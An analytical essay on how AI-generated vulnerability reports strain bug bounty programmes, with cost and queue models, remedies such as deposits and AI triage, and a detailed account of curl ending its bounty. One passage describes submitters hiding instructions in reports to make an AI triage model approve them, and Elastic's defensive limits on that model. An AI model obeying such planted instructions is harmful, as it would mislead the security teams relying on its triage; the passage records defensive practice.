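These measures might not have been enough. People can get around a personal limit by opening more accounts. Many kinds of flaw also can't be proved with a simple test, such as a file that crashes an existing fuzz target. For example, to judge a claim that a default setting is insecure, somebody has to consider how people use the software. But Google hasn't said whether it tried either measure, so it is hard to tell whether a full closure was necessary.

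Martin (2026) argues in *Google stopped paying for tails* that vulnerability reports have become a commodity and that the valuable work is now validating and fixing flaws. Martin wrote the piece for Xint, a security company that benefits if customers agree. Still, Google's choices fit the argument fairly well, since it stopped taking reports but kept paying for accepted patches.

Arntz, however, worries that the pause will discourage legitimate researchers, and Garland points out that ethical hackers now have fewer ways to earn money. Researchers as a group lose little money, because the whole OSS VRP accounted for only about 2% of Google's bounty payments in 2025, and some of that was for supply chain reports, which Google still accepts. But the loss could be serious for someone who has spent years learning the internals of Go or Angular, because that knowledge may not transfer to Google's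 cloud services.

The effect on security matters more than the lost income. Someone who finds a flaw in Angular can still report it to the maintainers, but no longer has a financial reason to do so. Attackers can run similar models on the same public code, so they may find flaws that honest researchers don't bother to report.

One possible defense of the pause is that Google searches its own code for flaws. Keverenge notes that Google spent much of 2026 praising its AI security agents, one of which has found more than 500 flaws in the company's web applications. That is good evidence that Google can find flaws without outside help in web applications it runs itself. It is little evidence of how well Google searches thousands of open source repositories, many of which are experiments that few people at the company may still look at.

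Keverenge also reports a warning from GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused operating system based on Android. GrapheneOS said Google had become "completely overwhelmed" by vulnerabilities that AI models were finding inside and outside the company. It said the volume was affecting how Google handled Android security fixes and adapted them for older versions. GrapheneOS depends on those fixes, so it is well placed to notice delays, though it can't see Google's internal queues. If GrapheneOS is right, Google has too many valid reports as well as false ones, and refusing submissions to the OSS VRP will solve only part of the problem.

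Arntz proposes having AI examine submissions first and pass on only those it can validate. Arntz argues that it wouldn't make sense for Google to filter by authorship, because AI-assisted reports can be valid and people can write bad ones unaided. Arntz admits that some researchers would find such a system maddening, like trying to get past a chatbot to reach a human. The system would probably be good at rejecting reports of invented crashes. Real bugs with doubtful consequences would be harder to judge, and a wrong rejection could leave a serious flaw unfixed.

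## Why checking a report costs more than filing one

Google adopted its proof rule and paused the program because a report now takes almost no effort to produce but still takes a person hours to check. A simple model helps show how much this matters.

Let p be the chance that a programme accepts a report, B the bounty, and s the submitter's cost of producing and filing the report, including their time. A submitter who cares only about money files when p × B is greater than s. Let V be the value of a valid report to the programme, and c the cost of checking a report, valid or not. On average, the programme gains when p × (V − B) is greater than c.

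A report is therefore worth filing when p is above s / B, and worth checking when p is above c / (V − B). These two thresholds can be far apart. If the first is lower, people can profit from filing reports that the programme loses money by checking.

### The break-even point

Suppose, for illustration, that a valid report is worth $6,000 to the programme, the bounty is $1,000, and checking each report costs $250, or about three and a half hours of a security engineer's time. A valid report is then worth $5,000 after the bounty, so the programme breaks even when 5% of reports are valid (250 / 5,000), or nineteen wrong reports for every right one.

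If a report costs $300 to produce, the submitter needs a 30% chance of success to break even on a $1,000 bounty. Submitters who do this calculation send only reports that the programme is willing to receive. If a language model cuts the cost to $1, the submitter needs only a 0.1% chance.

| Chance of acceptance | Submitter's average gain at s = $300 | Submitter's average gain at s = $1 | Programme's average gain |
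|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $100 | $399 | $1,750 |
| 5% | −$250 | $49 | $0 |
| 1% | −$290 | $9 | −$200 |
| 0.1% | −$299 | $0 | −$245 |

Someone who spends $100 filing a hundred reports, each with a 1% chance of earning a bounty, can expect to earn one. The programme spends $25,000 checking the reports and $1,000 on the bounty to learn of one flaw worth $6,000.

The two thresholds are equal when B = V × s / (s + c), so the bounty should be the same share of the flaw's value as the submitter's cost is of the total cost. If s is $300, the bounty is about $3,270, so the programme in the example could have paid much more than $1,000 without attracting reports it didn't want. If s is $1, the bounty is about $24.

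Real submitters don't calculate this carefully, and many overestimate p. About 15% of curl's bounty reports had been confirmed by early 2024, far below 30% but still well above the example's break-even point.

### A $315 scan and $128,000 of checking

In his October talk, Stenberg quoted a real example of the gap between s and c from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. The company used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run a basic scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in model fees and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity.

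Contrast Security assumed that an engineer costs $150,000 a year, or about $72 an hour, and needs 30 minutes to read a finding, trace the code and reach a judgment. On those assumptions, checking all the findings would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000. Each finding costs 9 cents to produce and $36 to check, about 400 times as much.

This assumes that every finding gets half an hour. A team could spend less by checking only the 1,000 high-severity findings, which would cost $36,000, or by grouping findings with the same cause. But half an hour is short for a bounty report. Stenberg says that a report to curl takes hours to days, and at four hours each, the full list would cost over $1 million.

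The application had also been through years of security testing, so most of the easy flaws were probably gone, which makes a high share of false findings more likely. Contrast Security sells tools that monitor running applications, so it benefits if customers distrust scans of source code.

The company also tried a more careful scan, with separate agents for different kinds of flaw. The findings were better, but it estimated that a full scan would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 with checking included. For a company scanning its own code, the cheap scan and the careful one therefore cost roughly the same overall.

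In a bug bounty, the submitter pays for the scan and the programme pays for the checks, so a submitter who wants to make money has a good reason to choose the $315 scan.

### The queue

Even with enough money, a programme can't hire and train security engineers in a week. Suppose a team can check 20 reports a week, but 25 arrive. The backlog grows by five a week, and after half a year a new report waits six and a half weeks before anyone looks at it.

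Delays begin before the team reaches its limit, because reports come in bursts and some take much longer than others. In the standard model of a queue, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). For a team that can check 20 reports a week, the average is a fifth of a week, or one working day, when 15 reports arrive each week, and a full week when 19 do.

A short surge in reports can create a backlog that takes months to clear. Submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. If arrivals at the example team rose from 15 a week to 60 for three weeks, it would build up a backlog of 120 reports. Once arrivals fell back to 15, the team could check only five backlogged reports a week, so it would need another 24 weeks to catch up.

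Valid reports wait alongside invalid ones because nobody can tell them apart without checking. In the meantime, the flaws they describe stay open to attackers. Once reviewers have more reports than they can check, making flaws easier to find doesn't help. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, similarly concludes that when verification takes far more resources than generation, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much people can verify.

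Some projects seem to cope by leaving reports undecided. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open source projects, filed between January 2024 and September 2026. They identified 396 reports of bugs discovered by AI. Fewer than a fifth of these got a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Of the 160 closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict.

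Only about 38% of the AI-discovered reports in the study had received a verdict, which shows how easily a true report can go unread. Most of these reports were about ordinary bugs in public trackers, so security teams may answer private reports more reliably.

### Why disproof takes longer

A maintainer can confirm a flaw with one input that triggers it, but to reject the report properly, they have to establish that no such input exists.

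Suppose ten places in the program call the function that copies a host name into 256 bytes. If one of them lets a long name through, a maintainer who checks them in random order will find it after five or six on average, and can then stop. If all ten are safe, the maintainer has to read all ten, and perhaps the code that calls them too. If the function is in a library, other people's programs call it as well, so the maintainer may not be able to check every call. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no method can determine for every possible program whether it contains an unsafe call like this.

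Failing to reproduce a reported flaw doesn't prove the report wrong, because the maintainer may have the wrong version or settings. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes a system that writes reproducers for bugs found by AI reviewers, and gives the same warning about the system's failures. According to *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026), even professional security teams struggle to reproduce flaws that are already public, because the reports leave out necessary details.

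A maintainer who wrongly accepts a report makes an unnecessary change, but one who wrongly rejects a report leaves a hole that attackers can use, so a careful maintainer will want stronger evidence to reject a report than to accept it.

A report about a function that doesn't exist is quick to rule out, but Stenberg finds that better reports take longer to assess, so c may rise as the models improve.

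### Why submitters don't check first

The person who wrote a report can often check it with the least effort, since they already know what they ran and what they saw. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) explains why reporters may not bother.

In their model, a hacker spends time t looking for suspected flaws and time v checking them. Looking produces D(t) suspected flaws, of which a fraction Φ are real. The hacker's payoff is b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v), where b is the bounty and W is the value of the hacker's time. Checking only lowers this payoff, because a real flaw earns the same bounty whether or not the hacker checked it, and a false report carries no penalty. The hacker therefore does best by not checking at all (v = 0), and the organisation pays to process the resulting false reports.

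Invalid reports were a problem long before language models. Laszka and colleagues cite figures from Bugcrowd, which marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes as invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. At HackerOne, the share was 54% before the company limited who could submit and how often. HackerOne said the limits reduced the share to about 25%.

The cost of writing a report used to give people some reason to check first, although the model has no separate term for it. If writing a report takes $100 worth of time and each suspected flaw has a 30% chance of being real, checking first saves an average of $70 in writing time, because the researcher doesn't write up the 70% that are false. When an AI writes the report for a few cents, checking first saves almost nothing on the writing.

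### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | Effect on the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bounty | Reduces B | Skilled researchers may leave, and unpaid submitters stay |
| Deposit | Makes a rejected report costly | Honest people lose money when a programme is wrong |
| Reputation or rate limit | Restricts how many cheap reports one person can send | People can open new accounts |
| Mandatory reproducer | Raises s and p, lowers c | A working reproducer doesn't prove that a flaw matters |
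| Paying for patches | Raises s and lowers the cost of a fix | Maintainers have to review the patches |
| Automatic triage | Lowers the average c | It rejects some valid reports |

Lower bounties may drive away the researchers who file the best reports. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of Google's decision in July 2024 to raise rewards in its main programme, by up to about 200% for the most important targets. The number of distinct flaws identified in reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7. The number of new researchers hardly changed, but a few of the newcomers were very productive.

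If lowering rewards has the opposite effect of raising them, a programme that cuts its rewards will lose its best researchers first and keep most of the casual ones. But the study covers 2023 and 2024, before AI-written reports became common, and today's casual submitters may respond more strongly to money, particularly those who run automated systems for profit.

A deposit addresses the problem in the 2016 model, which is that a false report costs its sender nothing. If the submitter forfeits d on rejection, filing pays only when p × B − (1 − p) × d is greater than s. In the example, a deposit of about $52 would raise the submitter's threshold from 0.1% to 5%, the programme's break-even point, without changing the bounty.

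Laszka and colleagues compared a similar idea, a deduction for each invalid report, with a minimum accuracy and a cap on the number of reports. Their simulation assumed that a fifth of suspected flaws were real and included two types of hacker, one better at checking than the other. The deduction improved the organisation's result by up to 52%, the accuracy rule by 31% and the cap by 13%. The cap was also the hardest to set well, because it suppressed good work if it was strict and did nothing if it was loose. None of the three helped if the bounty was too low.

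*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes rules that platforms now use to discourage low-quality reports. Cantina takes a deposit on each submission and keeps it if the report is spam or low-effort AI output, but refunds it if the researcher made an honest mistake. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn a bounty.

These rules depend on reviewers judging reports fairly. Oyama and colleagues describe how GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported leaked private keys. The recipients closed the reports without paying a bounty because they wanted proof of exploitation, which would have required an actual attack. If GitGuardian had had to pay a deposit, it could have lost that money even though its reports were correct.

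Per-person limits on reports also need identity checks to work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this point about AI-written submissions to bodies such as courts and patent offices.

Relying on reputation can also disadvantage reporters who have little of it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models what happens when academic papers become easier to write than to verify. In the model, readers ignore authors with a low reputation, check those in the middle and trust those at the top. Bug bounties may already favor reporters with higher reputations. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found 259 pairs of very similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%.

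Some of those pairs went to different programmes, which may have had good reasons to decide differently. Experienced reporters may also supply evidence that comparing the text misses. Still, a newcomer reporting a real flaw probably has a harder time, and strict reputation limits would add to that difficulty.

Requiring a reproducer changes more of the terms at once than any other measure. GitHub's bounty program has required a working demonstration since May 2026. Liu and colleagues found that the odds of a report being judged valid were more than twice as high when the reporter had used AI for reproduction and testing. They found no clear difference when the reporter had used AI to write the report.

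The quality of the reproducer matters too. Maintainers in the same study rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers but only 5.1% of others, although the AI group had just 34. And a reproducer can work without showing a vulnerability. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a proof of concept, in about 25 web applications. The researchers found many false positives, partly because some supposed flaws weren't vulnerabilities in the context of the application.

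*MobileCybench* (2026) suggests a way to automate more of this check. Maintainers write down what an attacker must never be able to do, such as read another user's messages, and turn each rule into a small program called a probe. They can run any submitted exploit and see whether it breaks a rule. Writing the probes took about 30 hours per application. At $72 an hour that is $2,160, so the probes would recover their cost after 60 reports if they saved half an hour on each. This suits an application that receives many reports better than thousands of small repositories.

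Submitters can check reports themselves before filing them. Liu et al. filed 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. They first reran every reproducer on the latest version and had colleagues look for misuse of the software's interface. Maintainers accepted 37 reports and rejected two, and the other 14 had no verdict yet. AI-found bugs can evidently make good reports when somebody checks them first, but a bounty alone gives people little reason to check.

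Including a patch also makes a report more work to submit, though less than it once did, and helps most when writing the fix is a large part of the work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that reward programmes will pay more for reports that make flaws easier to fix as suspected flaws become easy to generate. For a small bug, however, deciding whether it is a vulnerability may take a day even if the fix takes ten minutes.

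### The cost of keeping people out

Every barrier deters some people with valid reports but does not deter attackers, who never use the programme. Oyama and colleagues included this effect in a model where researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. In the model, barriers reduce what the programme spends on triage, but they also leave fewer researchers looking for flaws, so attackers find them first more often.

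The barriers pay off only if the cost of triage is above a certain threshold, which rises with the damage an attack would do. In the numerical example, tripling the cost of a successful attack made the threshold about 1.8 times higher. Organisations with the most to lose from an attack therefore have the strongest reason to keep paying for triage.

Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that the model contains no low-quality reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the barriers. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws, which is only partly true. Its result is more useful as a warning about the drawbacks of barriers than as an estimate of their overall effect.

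By the paper's test, a new rule has definitely helped if it saves more money than the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the damage from one attack. If a programme loses five such reports and each flaw could cause $20,000 of damage, savings of more than $100,000 justify the rule even if attackers find all five flaws. Smaller savings may still be enough, because attackers probably won't find every flaw. Google could apply this test to its pause, but outsiders don't have the figures.

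### Filtering with AI

A filter that removes bad reports without deterring good researchers would be better than any barrier. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, 5% of them valid, and an automatic filter correctly classifies 90% of the valid reports and 90% of the invalid ones. It passes 45 of the 50 valid reports, losing five real flaws, and mistakenly passes 95 of the 950 invalid ones. The staff then have 140 reports to read instead of 1,000, and almost a third of those are valid.

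At $250 a check, the filter saves $215,000. If it costs $2 a report to run, the net saving is $213,000, or about $42,600 for each lost flaw. The filter is worth using unless the flaws it rejects are worth more than that on average. It therefore makes sense for minor bugs in a sample project, but not for flaws that let attackers take over a widely used library.

The result also depends on what share of reports are valid. If the same 50 valid reports arrive among 10,000, the filter passes 45 valid and 995 invalid ones. Only about 4% of the reports staff read are then valid, slightly less than before the filter existed.

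Submitters will adapt as well. If a false report has a 10% chance of getting through the filter and each new wording is an independent attempt, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions passes. Ten versions cost the submitter about $10, so a filter probably also needs a limit on submissions.

A real filter may not be right 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues tested several models on 9,942 public HackerOne reports. GPT-5, with no extra guidance, recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. At those rates it would pass 734 of the 1,000 reports in the example, so it would hardly help.

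The researchers then gave GPT-5 similar past reports, with explanations of why reviewers had rejected the invalid ones. It now recognised 89% of valid reports and 86% of invalid ones, close to the figures in the example. But they tested this on only one category, information disclosure, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5. The improvement came from telling the same model how reviewers decide, which suggests that a programme's own records are valuable for building a filter.

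The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 bug bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. An engineer usually needs 30 to 60 minutes to check each one. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a system that analyses a report, has a second AI reviewer challenge the result, and tries to reproduce promising flaws on a temporary machine. The system typically costs about $2 a report.

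The system agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a system that rejected every report would also score 85% if 85% of them were invalid. During calibration on a smaller sample, people had also accepted 68% of the reports the system accepted, up from 52% at the start. A person at Elastic still makes every final decision, so the full cost of a check is more than $2.

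This kind of filter also has to read text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in a report telling the model to approve it. Elastic therefore doesn't give the model its HackerOne password or let it post replies.

In other tests, models had trouble telling real vulnerabilities from false ones and rating their severity. Contrast Security had three models vote on 523 findings from its scans. They confirmed 15% as real and referred 57% for more analysis, but when engineers reviewed the results, half of the remaining findings were still false. In *Narratives Mislead* (2026), the best prompting method gave the right severity level to just under half of 240 bounty reports, only ten percentage points better than rating every report medium. A team with a long queue needs accurate severity ratings to know what to read first.

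### Where the model fails

In the model, the submitter wants money. People who file for credit, or in good faith on a chatbot's advice, may keep filing when B is zero.

It also counts all of the programme's costs together, although volunteers' time doesn't appear in Google's budget. A programme can seem worthwhile to the company funding it while exhausting the people who maintain the code.

Duplicates are another difficulty. If ten people accurately report the same flaw, only one report gives the programme new information. In the model's terms, p is 10%, and a filter that only checks whether reports are true won't raise it.

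The model fits worst when most reports are true. If p is 60%, the programme in the example gains $2,750 from an average check, so under the model it should welcome every report. But the team can still check only 20 a week, and it now has 12 flaws a week to fix and announce. Liu and colleagues found that, among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the valid share rose by about five percentage points a quarter. Over the same period, the share without a clear verdict grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026.

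A valid report may also be worth less than it used to be. Stenberg says new findings tend to be less serious. If the average valid report is worth $1,200 instead of $6,000 and the bounty stays at $1,000, the programme loses an average of $130 on each report it checks, even if 60% are valid. Better filtering can't eliminate the loss, because the programme would still lose $50 per report if all of them were valid.

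## curl: the bounty ended, the false reports stopped, the load grew

Under the cost model, a programme that stops paying should lose everyone who files reports only for money. curl stopped paying eight months before Google's pause, and Stenberg has regularly published figures on its reports since then. Fabricated reports nearly disappeared within a few months. But the total number of reports kept growing, and by summer the maintainers were so worn out that they refused all reports for a month.

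### The last year of the bounty

curl opened its bounty in April 2019, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. For years the confirmed rate, which is the share of reports that the team accepts as vulnerabilities, stayed above 15%. In 2025 it fell below 5%. As Brockmeier reported, Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience that one report in six used to be real, and that it was now more like one in 20 or 30.

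Obvious fabrications explain only part of this decline. In his weekly email *Daniel's week, May 9, 2025*, Stenberg counted 32 reports so far that year. The team had confirmed two and classed six as slop. Stenberg suspected that some of the other 24 were slop too, but the team couldn't be sure. Blocking the six it recognised would have raised the confirmed rate only from 6% to 8%.

By the end of 2025, reports were coming faster and getting longer. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week, December 27, 2025* that curl received nine reports in the last full week of December and confirmed one. People had used AI for almost all of them, and one report was 736 lines long.

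Stenberg tried milder measures before he ended the bounty. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. He shamed them in public, which helped a little. He thought most of these reporters were after the money, and that this was why they labelled every report critical, the rating with the highest reward.

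curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the new policy, which says the money had tempted people too strongly to look for problems, or invent them, "in bad faith". The project also stopped helping people who found bugs to claim rewards from anyone else. The Internet Bug Bounty had been paying curl's rewards, so the team was trying to save time rather than money.

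### A month on GitHub

On 1 February the team also left HackerOne and began taking reports through GitHub, where it already kept its code. This makes the effect of ending the bounty hard to measure.

Stenberg soon regretted the move. In *curl security moves again* (2026) he announced that the project would return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. GitHub emailed the full text of every report, which could leak a secret flaw. The team couldn't discuss a report without the reporter seeing the discussion, and couldn't label reports as slop to count them. It also couldn't publish rejected reports. curl eventually publishes every report, even the bad ones, and the public shaming depends on that.

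Stenberg's view of the bounty's effect changed several times that month. On 4 February, four days after the bounty ended, he posted that according to early data "turning off the bug-bounty may not make much difference". Eight days later, in *Daniel's week, February 12, 2026*, he wrote that the number of reports had gone down but slop had already turned up in the new inbox. By 25 February he found that the flow had "dried out substantially", and wondered whether people hadn't worked out where to send their reports.

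They probably hadn't. curl received only eight reports during its month on GitHub and confirmed one. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week, February 27, 2026* that new reports arrived as soon as the HackerOne form reopened, as if people had been waiting for it.

### Better reports, and more of them

In mid-March, Stenberg still thought it was far too early to draw conclusions. He wrote in *Daniel's week, March 13, 2026* that slop "may" have dropped and that no reporter had asked about the missing reward.

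Five weeks later, in *High-Quality Chaos* (22 April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16%, about where it had been in 2024. Many more of the remaining reports described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate was already more than double that of earlier years.

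The team's work grew even though a larger share of reports was confirmed. In autumn 2025, Stenberg had counted three or four reports a week, with fewer than 5% confirmed, which left the team a little over three a week to reject. At twice the volume and a confirmed rate of 15.5%, it had about six a week to reject. It also had one new vulnerability a week to fix and announce, up from about one every six weeks.

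Even at its best, curl confirms only about one report in six as a vulnerability. If Google counts reports the same way, it could truthfully call the vast majority of its submissions "not valid" even if nobody had made anything up.

Some of the rejected reports were close calls. In one April week, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, while several others resulted from unclear documentation, according to *Daniel's week, April 11, 2026*. The following Friday, the team confirmed what would have been the seventh vulnerability for its next release, then decided it was just a bug, as Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week, April 18, 2026*. If seven experienced maintainers can change their minds within an afternoon about whether a bug is a vulnerability, reporters and language models will probably misjudge some bugs too.

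By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he now spent almost all his days on these reports. About halfway to the next release, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for it, a project record.

Stenberg had been working fifty-hour weeks on curl since 2019, by choice. Now he was working more, and for the first time his wife was worried about his hours. He described the pressure as mostly mental. The team did not have to read the reports, but they felt responsible for software with some thirty billion installations and knew the backlog would grow if they fell behind.

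### July: no reports at all

In June the project announced that it would not accept or handle vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl summer of bliss* that the HackerOne form would close on 1 July and reopen on 3 August, and that the team would ignore reports sent by email. Ordinary bug reports and code changes could continue on GitHub. The team postponed its next release by two weeks to leave time for any backlog. Companies with a paid support contract would get their usual service, but everyone else would have to wait until August, even in an emergency.

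This was a bigger step than ending the bounty, and closer to what Google did in October, because curl refused even reports it would not have had to pay for. It was also much shorter and covered every kind of flaw.

Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relief within days. They reviewed waiting code, filled gaps in the documentation and took holidays. One person sent a vulnerability report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. Before the break, somebody reminded the team that organisations which issue their own CVE numbers must respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case came up.

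Nobody bought a support contract to cover the month. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have missed the announcement, or been unable to approve a contract in the two weeks before the closure.

At more than one report a day, finders should have had thirty or more waiting when the July pause ended in August. The first arrived within half an hour, but the team received only seven that week and confirmed one, which it rated low, Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week, August 8, 2026*. So the pause apparently did more than delay most of July's reports. Some people may have turned to other projects, since Stenberg saw no slowdown on the other security teams he belongs to. Others may file a report only because a tool has just given them one and a form is open. If so, a pause permanently removes some of the load, but it may also remove some true reports, and nobody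 can tell how many.

On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2, an older version of the web protocol. Under conditions that are hard to meet, a malicious server could make curl run the attacker's code. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated its severity high, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was the first flaw above medium severity that curl had confirmed since 2023. If the researcher had reported it on 2 July, during the closure, the team would not have read the report for a month.

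### The October flood

The 14 October release fixed that flaw and 21 less serious ones, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). That weekend, as Stenberg tried to catch up on reports, new ones began arriving at a rate of about ten a day and continued for days, he wrote in *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*. If each report takes four hours to assess, ten a day would keep five people busy full-time. The team had already confirmed thirteen vulnerabilities for the following release.

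Many people told Stenberg to ignore the slop, but he answered in *ignore the slop* (2026) that fabricated reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months. All of them had involved AI to some extent, but they were typically accurate. They often came with a good reproducer, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work and now takes a prompt or two.

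Stenberg now complains mostly about how minor the findings are. curl's library has hundreds of options that programs can combine in almost endless ways, and the models keep trying combinations. Some of these do something unexpected, but no real program is likely to use them. Others fail every time, so any developer who tried one would notice at once. Stenberg doesn't think announcing such flaws protects anybody.

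The reports are also too long. They run to hundreds of lines and often explain the same thing several times. Stenberg asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, partly as a test, because somebody who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences hasn't understood it well enough to report it.

Duplicate reports add to what maintainers have to read. Stenberg noticed in April that curl was receiving very detailed duplicates that people would not have written by hand.

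The same thing had begun to happen with proposed code changes. Stenberg saw a steep rise in AI-assisted patches during October, and suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had written. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposals, whether or not they use AI. Other programmes may run into the same problem if they ask for patches in order to avoid bad reports.

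### Minor flaws in public

After that week the security team changed how it handles most vulnerabilities. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) sets out the new policy, which took effect on 26 October.

Reporters must now first guess how severe a flaw is. If they think it is low or medium, they report it in curl's public issue tracker on GitHub. If they think it is high or critical, they use the private HackerOne form, which is also open to anyone who is unsure. When the team considers a private report low or medium, it closes and publishes the report and asks the reporter to file it again on GitHub. That will happen often if people keep using the form, because the team could quickly rate more than 90% of recent years' submissions below high severity.

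In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg described how curl handles a public report. A maintainer labels it as needing assessment, and anyone may comment. The team then decides whether the flaw is an ordinary bug or a vulnerability of low or medium severity, and reconsiders if someone objects convincingly. Maintainers merge a fix as soon as it works. They also write the advisory in public, but send the details to the central CVE database only on the day the fixed version is released. That can be several weeks later, and most scanners and security teams receive no information about the flaw until then.

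Stenberg acknowledged that the project was doing this to survive, and that it doesn't reduce the work each report takes. He hopes more people will share the work. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, many researchers immediately use AI models to check the fixes for gaps and look for similar mistakes elsewhere. If they could see the fixes earlier, they might find those problems before the release. Operating system distributors could also follow the fixes sooner.

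It is unclear whether outsiders will do this work. The first public reports gave the maintainers a little more of it, because most of their titles didn't mention security and somebody had to notice that the reports described possible vulnerabilities.

Attackers can read the tracker too. Stenberg admits that this will give them a "slightly longer window" to exploit flaws, and sees no way to avoid it. They had some chance before, because the team already merged fixes for low- and medium-severity flaws openly, but attackers had to pick out the right change among about ten a day and work out what it repaired. Now they may find an explanation and a working reproducer before there is any fix. curl normally leaves about eight weeks between releases, and many users take longer than that to update.

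A reporter could also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg considers this unlikely, because it is basically unheard of for reporters to understate a problem. That is good evidence about people who wanted a reward or a reputation, but weaker evidence about someone who passes on a model's rating in good faith. The HTTP/2 flaw from September would most likely have caused only a crash in a real attack, and a less thorough finder could have stopped after finding the crash. curl doesn't count most crashes that a server can cause as vulnerabilities, so that finder might well have described the flaw in public.

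### Why the team can't ignore low-severity flaws

The team discussed dismissing every flaw it rated low. But a reporter who is refused a CVE can appeal to MITRE, which runs the CVE system. If the flaw is a real vulnerability, someone else will then issue the CVE, and curl will have to deal with it anyway.

One appeal took up much of the first half of 2026. It concerned a mistake in how curl checks the certificates that prove a website's identity. A certificate for *.example.com covers any name with something in place of the asterisk, such as www.example.com, but curl also accepted it for .example.com, which has nothing before the dot. The internet's naming system can't look up such a name, so an attacker would mostly need to be on the victim's machine or network already. The maintainers fixed the mistake in December 2025 and added tests, but they judged the risk to be lower than "low" and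 issued no CVE.

The reporter appealed on 10 February. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *a CVE dispute* that MITRE asked the team for its reasons, then asked again in May and June. Each time the team sent much the same answer and a link to the same public discussion. MITRE agreed with curl on 24 June. The report had been accurate and the bug was long fixed, but the team spent another four and a half months on the dispute over how to classify it.

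The ruling does let the project refuse a CVE for a real mistake that no attacker could plausibly use, and Stenberg now intends to do so more often. He has a good argument, because security teams around the world have to check and update their copies after every curl CVE. Refusing more CVEs would also lower the confirmed rate, so future figures may look worse even if the reports stay the same.

Stenberg thinks the project has to act on anything above that line. The project gives no legal guarantee, but some of its developers sell support, and their customers pay for secure releases. He also considers it a betrayal of users to leave a proven vulnerability unfixed because he dislikes how somebody found it.

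### Did ending the bounty stop the false reports?

The AI slop disappeared within about three months of curl ending its bounty, but that doesn't prove the money caused it. The team also changed platforms on the day the bounty ended and changed back a month later, and the AI models meanwhile kept improving.

| Period | Reward | Platform | Reports a week | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to early May 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About 2 | 2 of 32 |
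| A week in late December 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 9 | 1 of 9 |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | About 2 | 1 of 8 |
| A week in April 2026 | No | HackerOne | 7 | 1 of 7 |
| First week of August 2026 | No | HackerOne | 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Late October 2026 | No | HackerOne | Up to 70 | Not given |

The single weeks had too few reports to judge quality with much confidence. In February, for example, one of eight reports was confirmed, compared with 5% in 2025. Even if the true rate had still been 5%, the team would have had about a one in three chance of getting at least one genuine report among eight.

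If the reward was the main reason people sent slop, they should have stopped once they heard it was gone, and the timing fits fairly well. Some slop still reached the GitHub inbox in the first two weeks, but news takes time to spread, and by mid-March every reporter seemed to know there was no money. Stenberg's remark of 4 February that ending the bounty might not matter is weak evidence, because it rested on a few days of data.

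A better reason for doubt is that slop reports also reached projects that had never paid for reports. An audience member at FOSDEM said their project had seen a 600% increase in them despite never having had a bounty, so money can't have been the only motive there.

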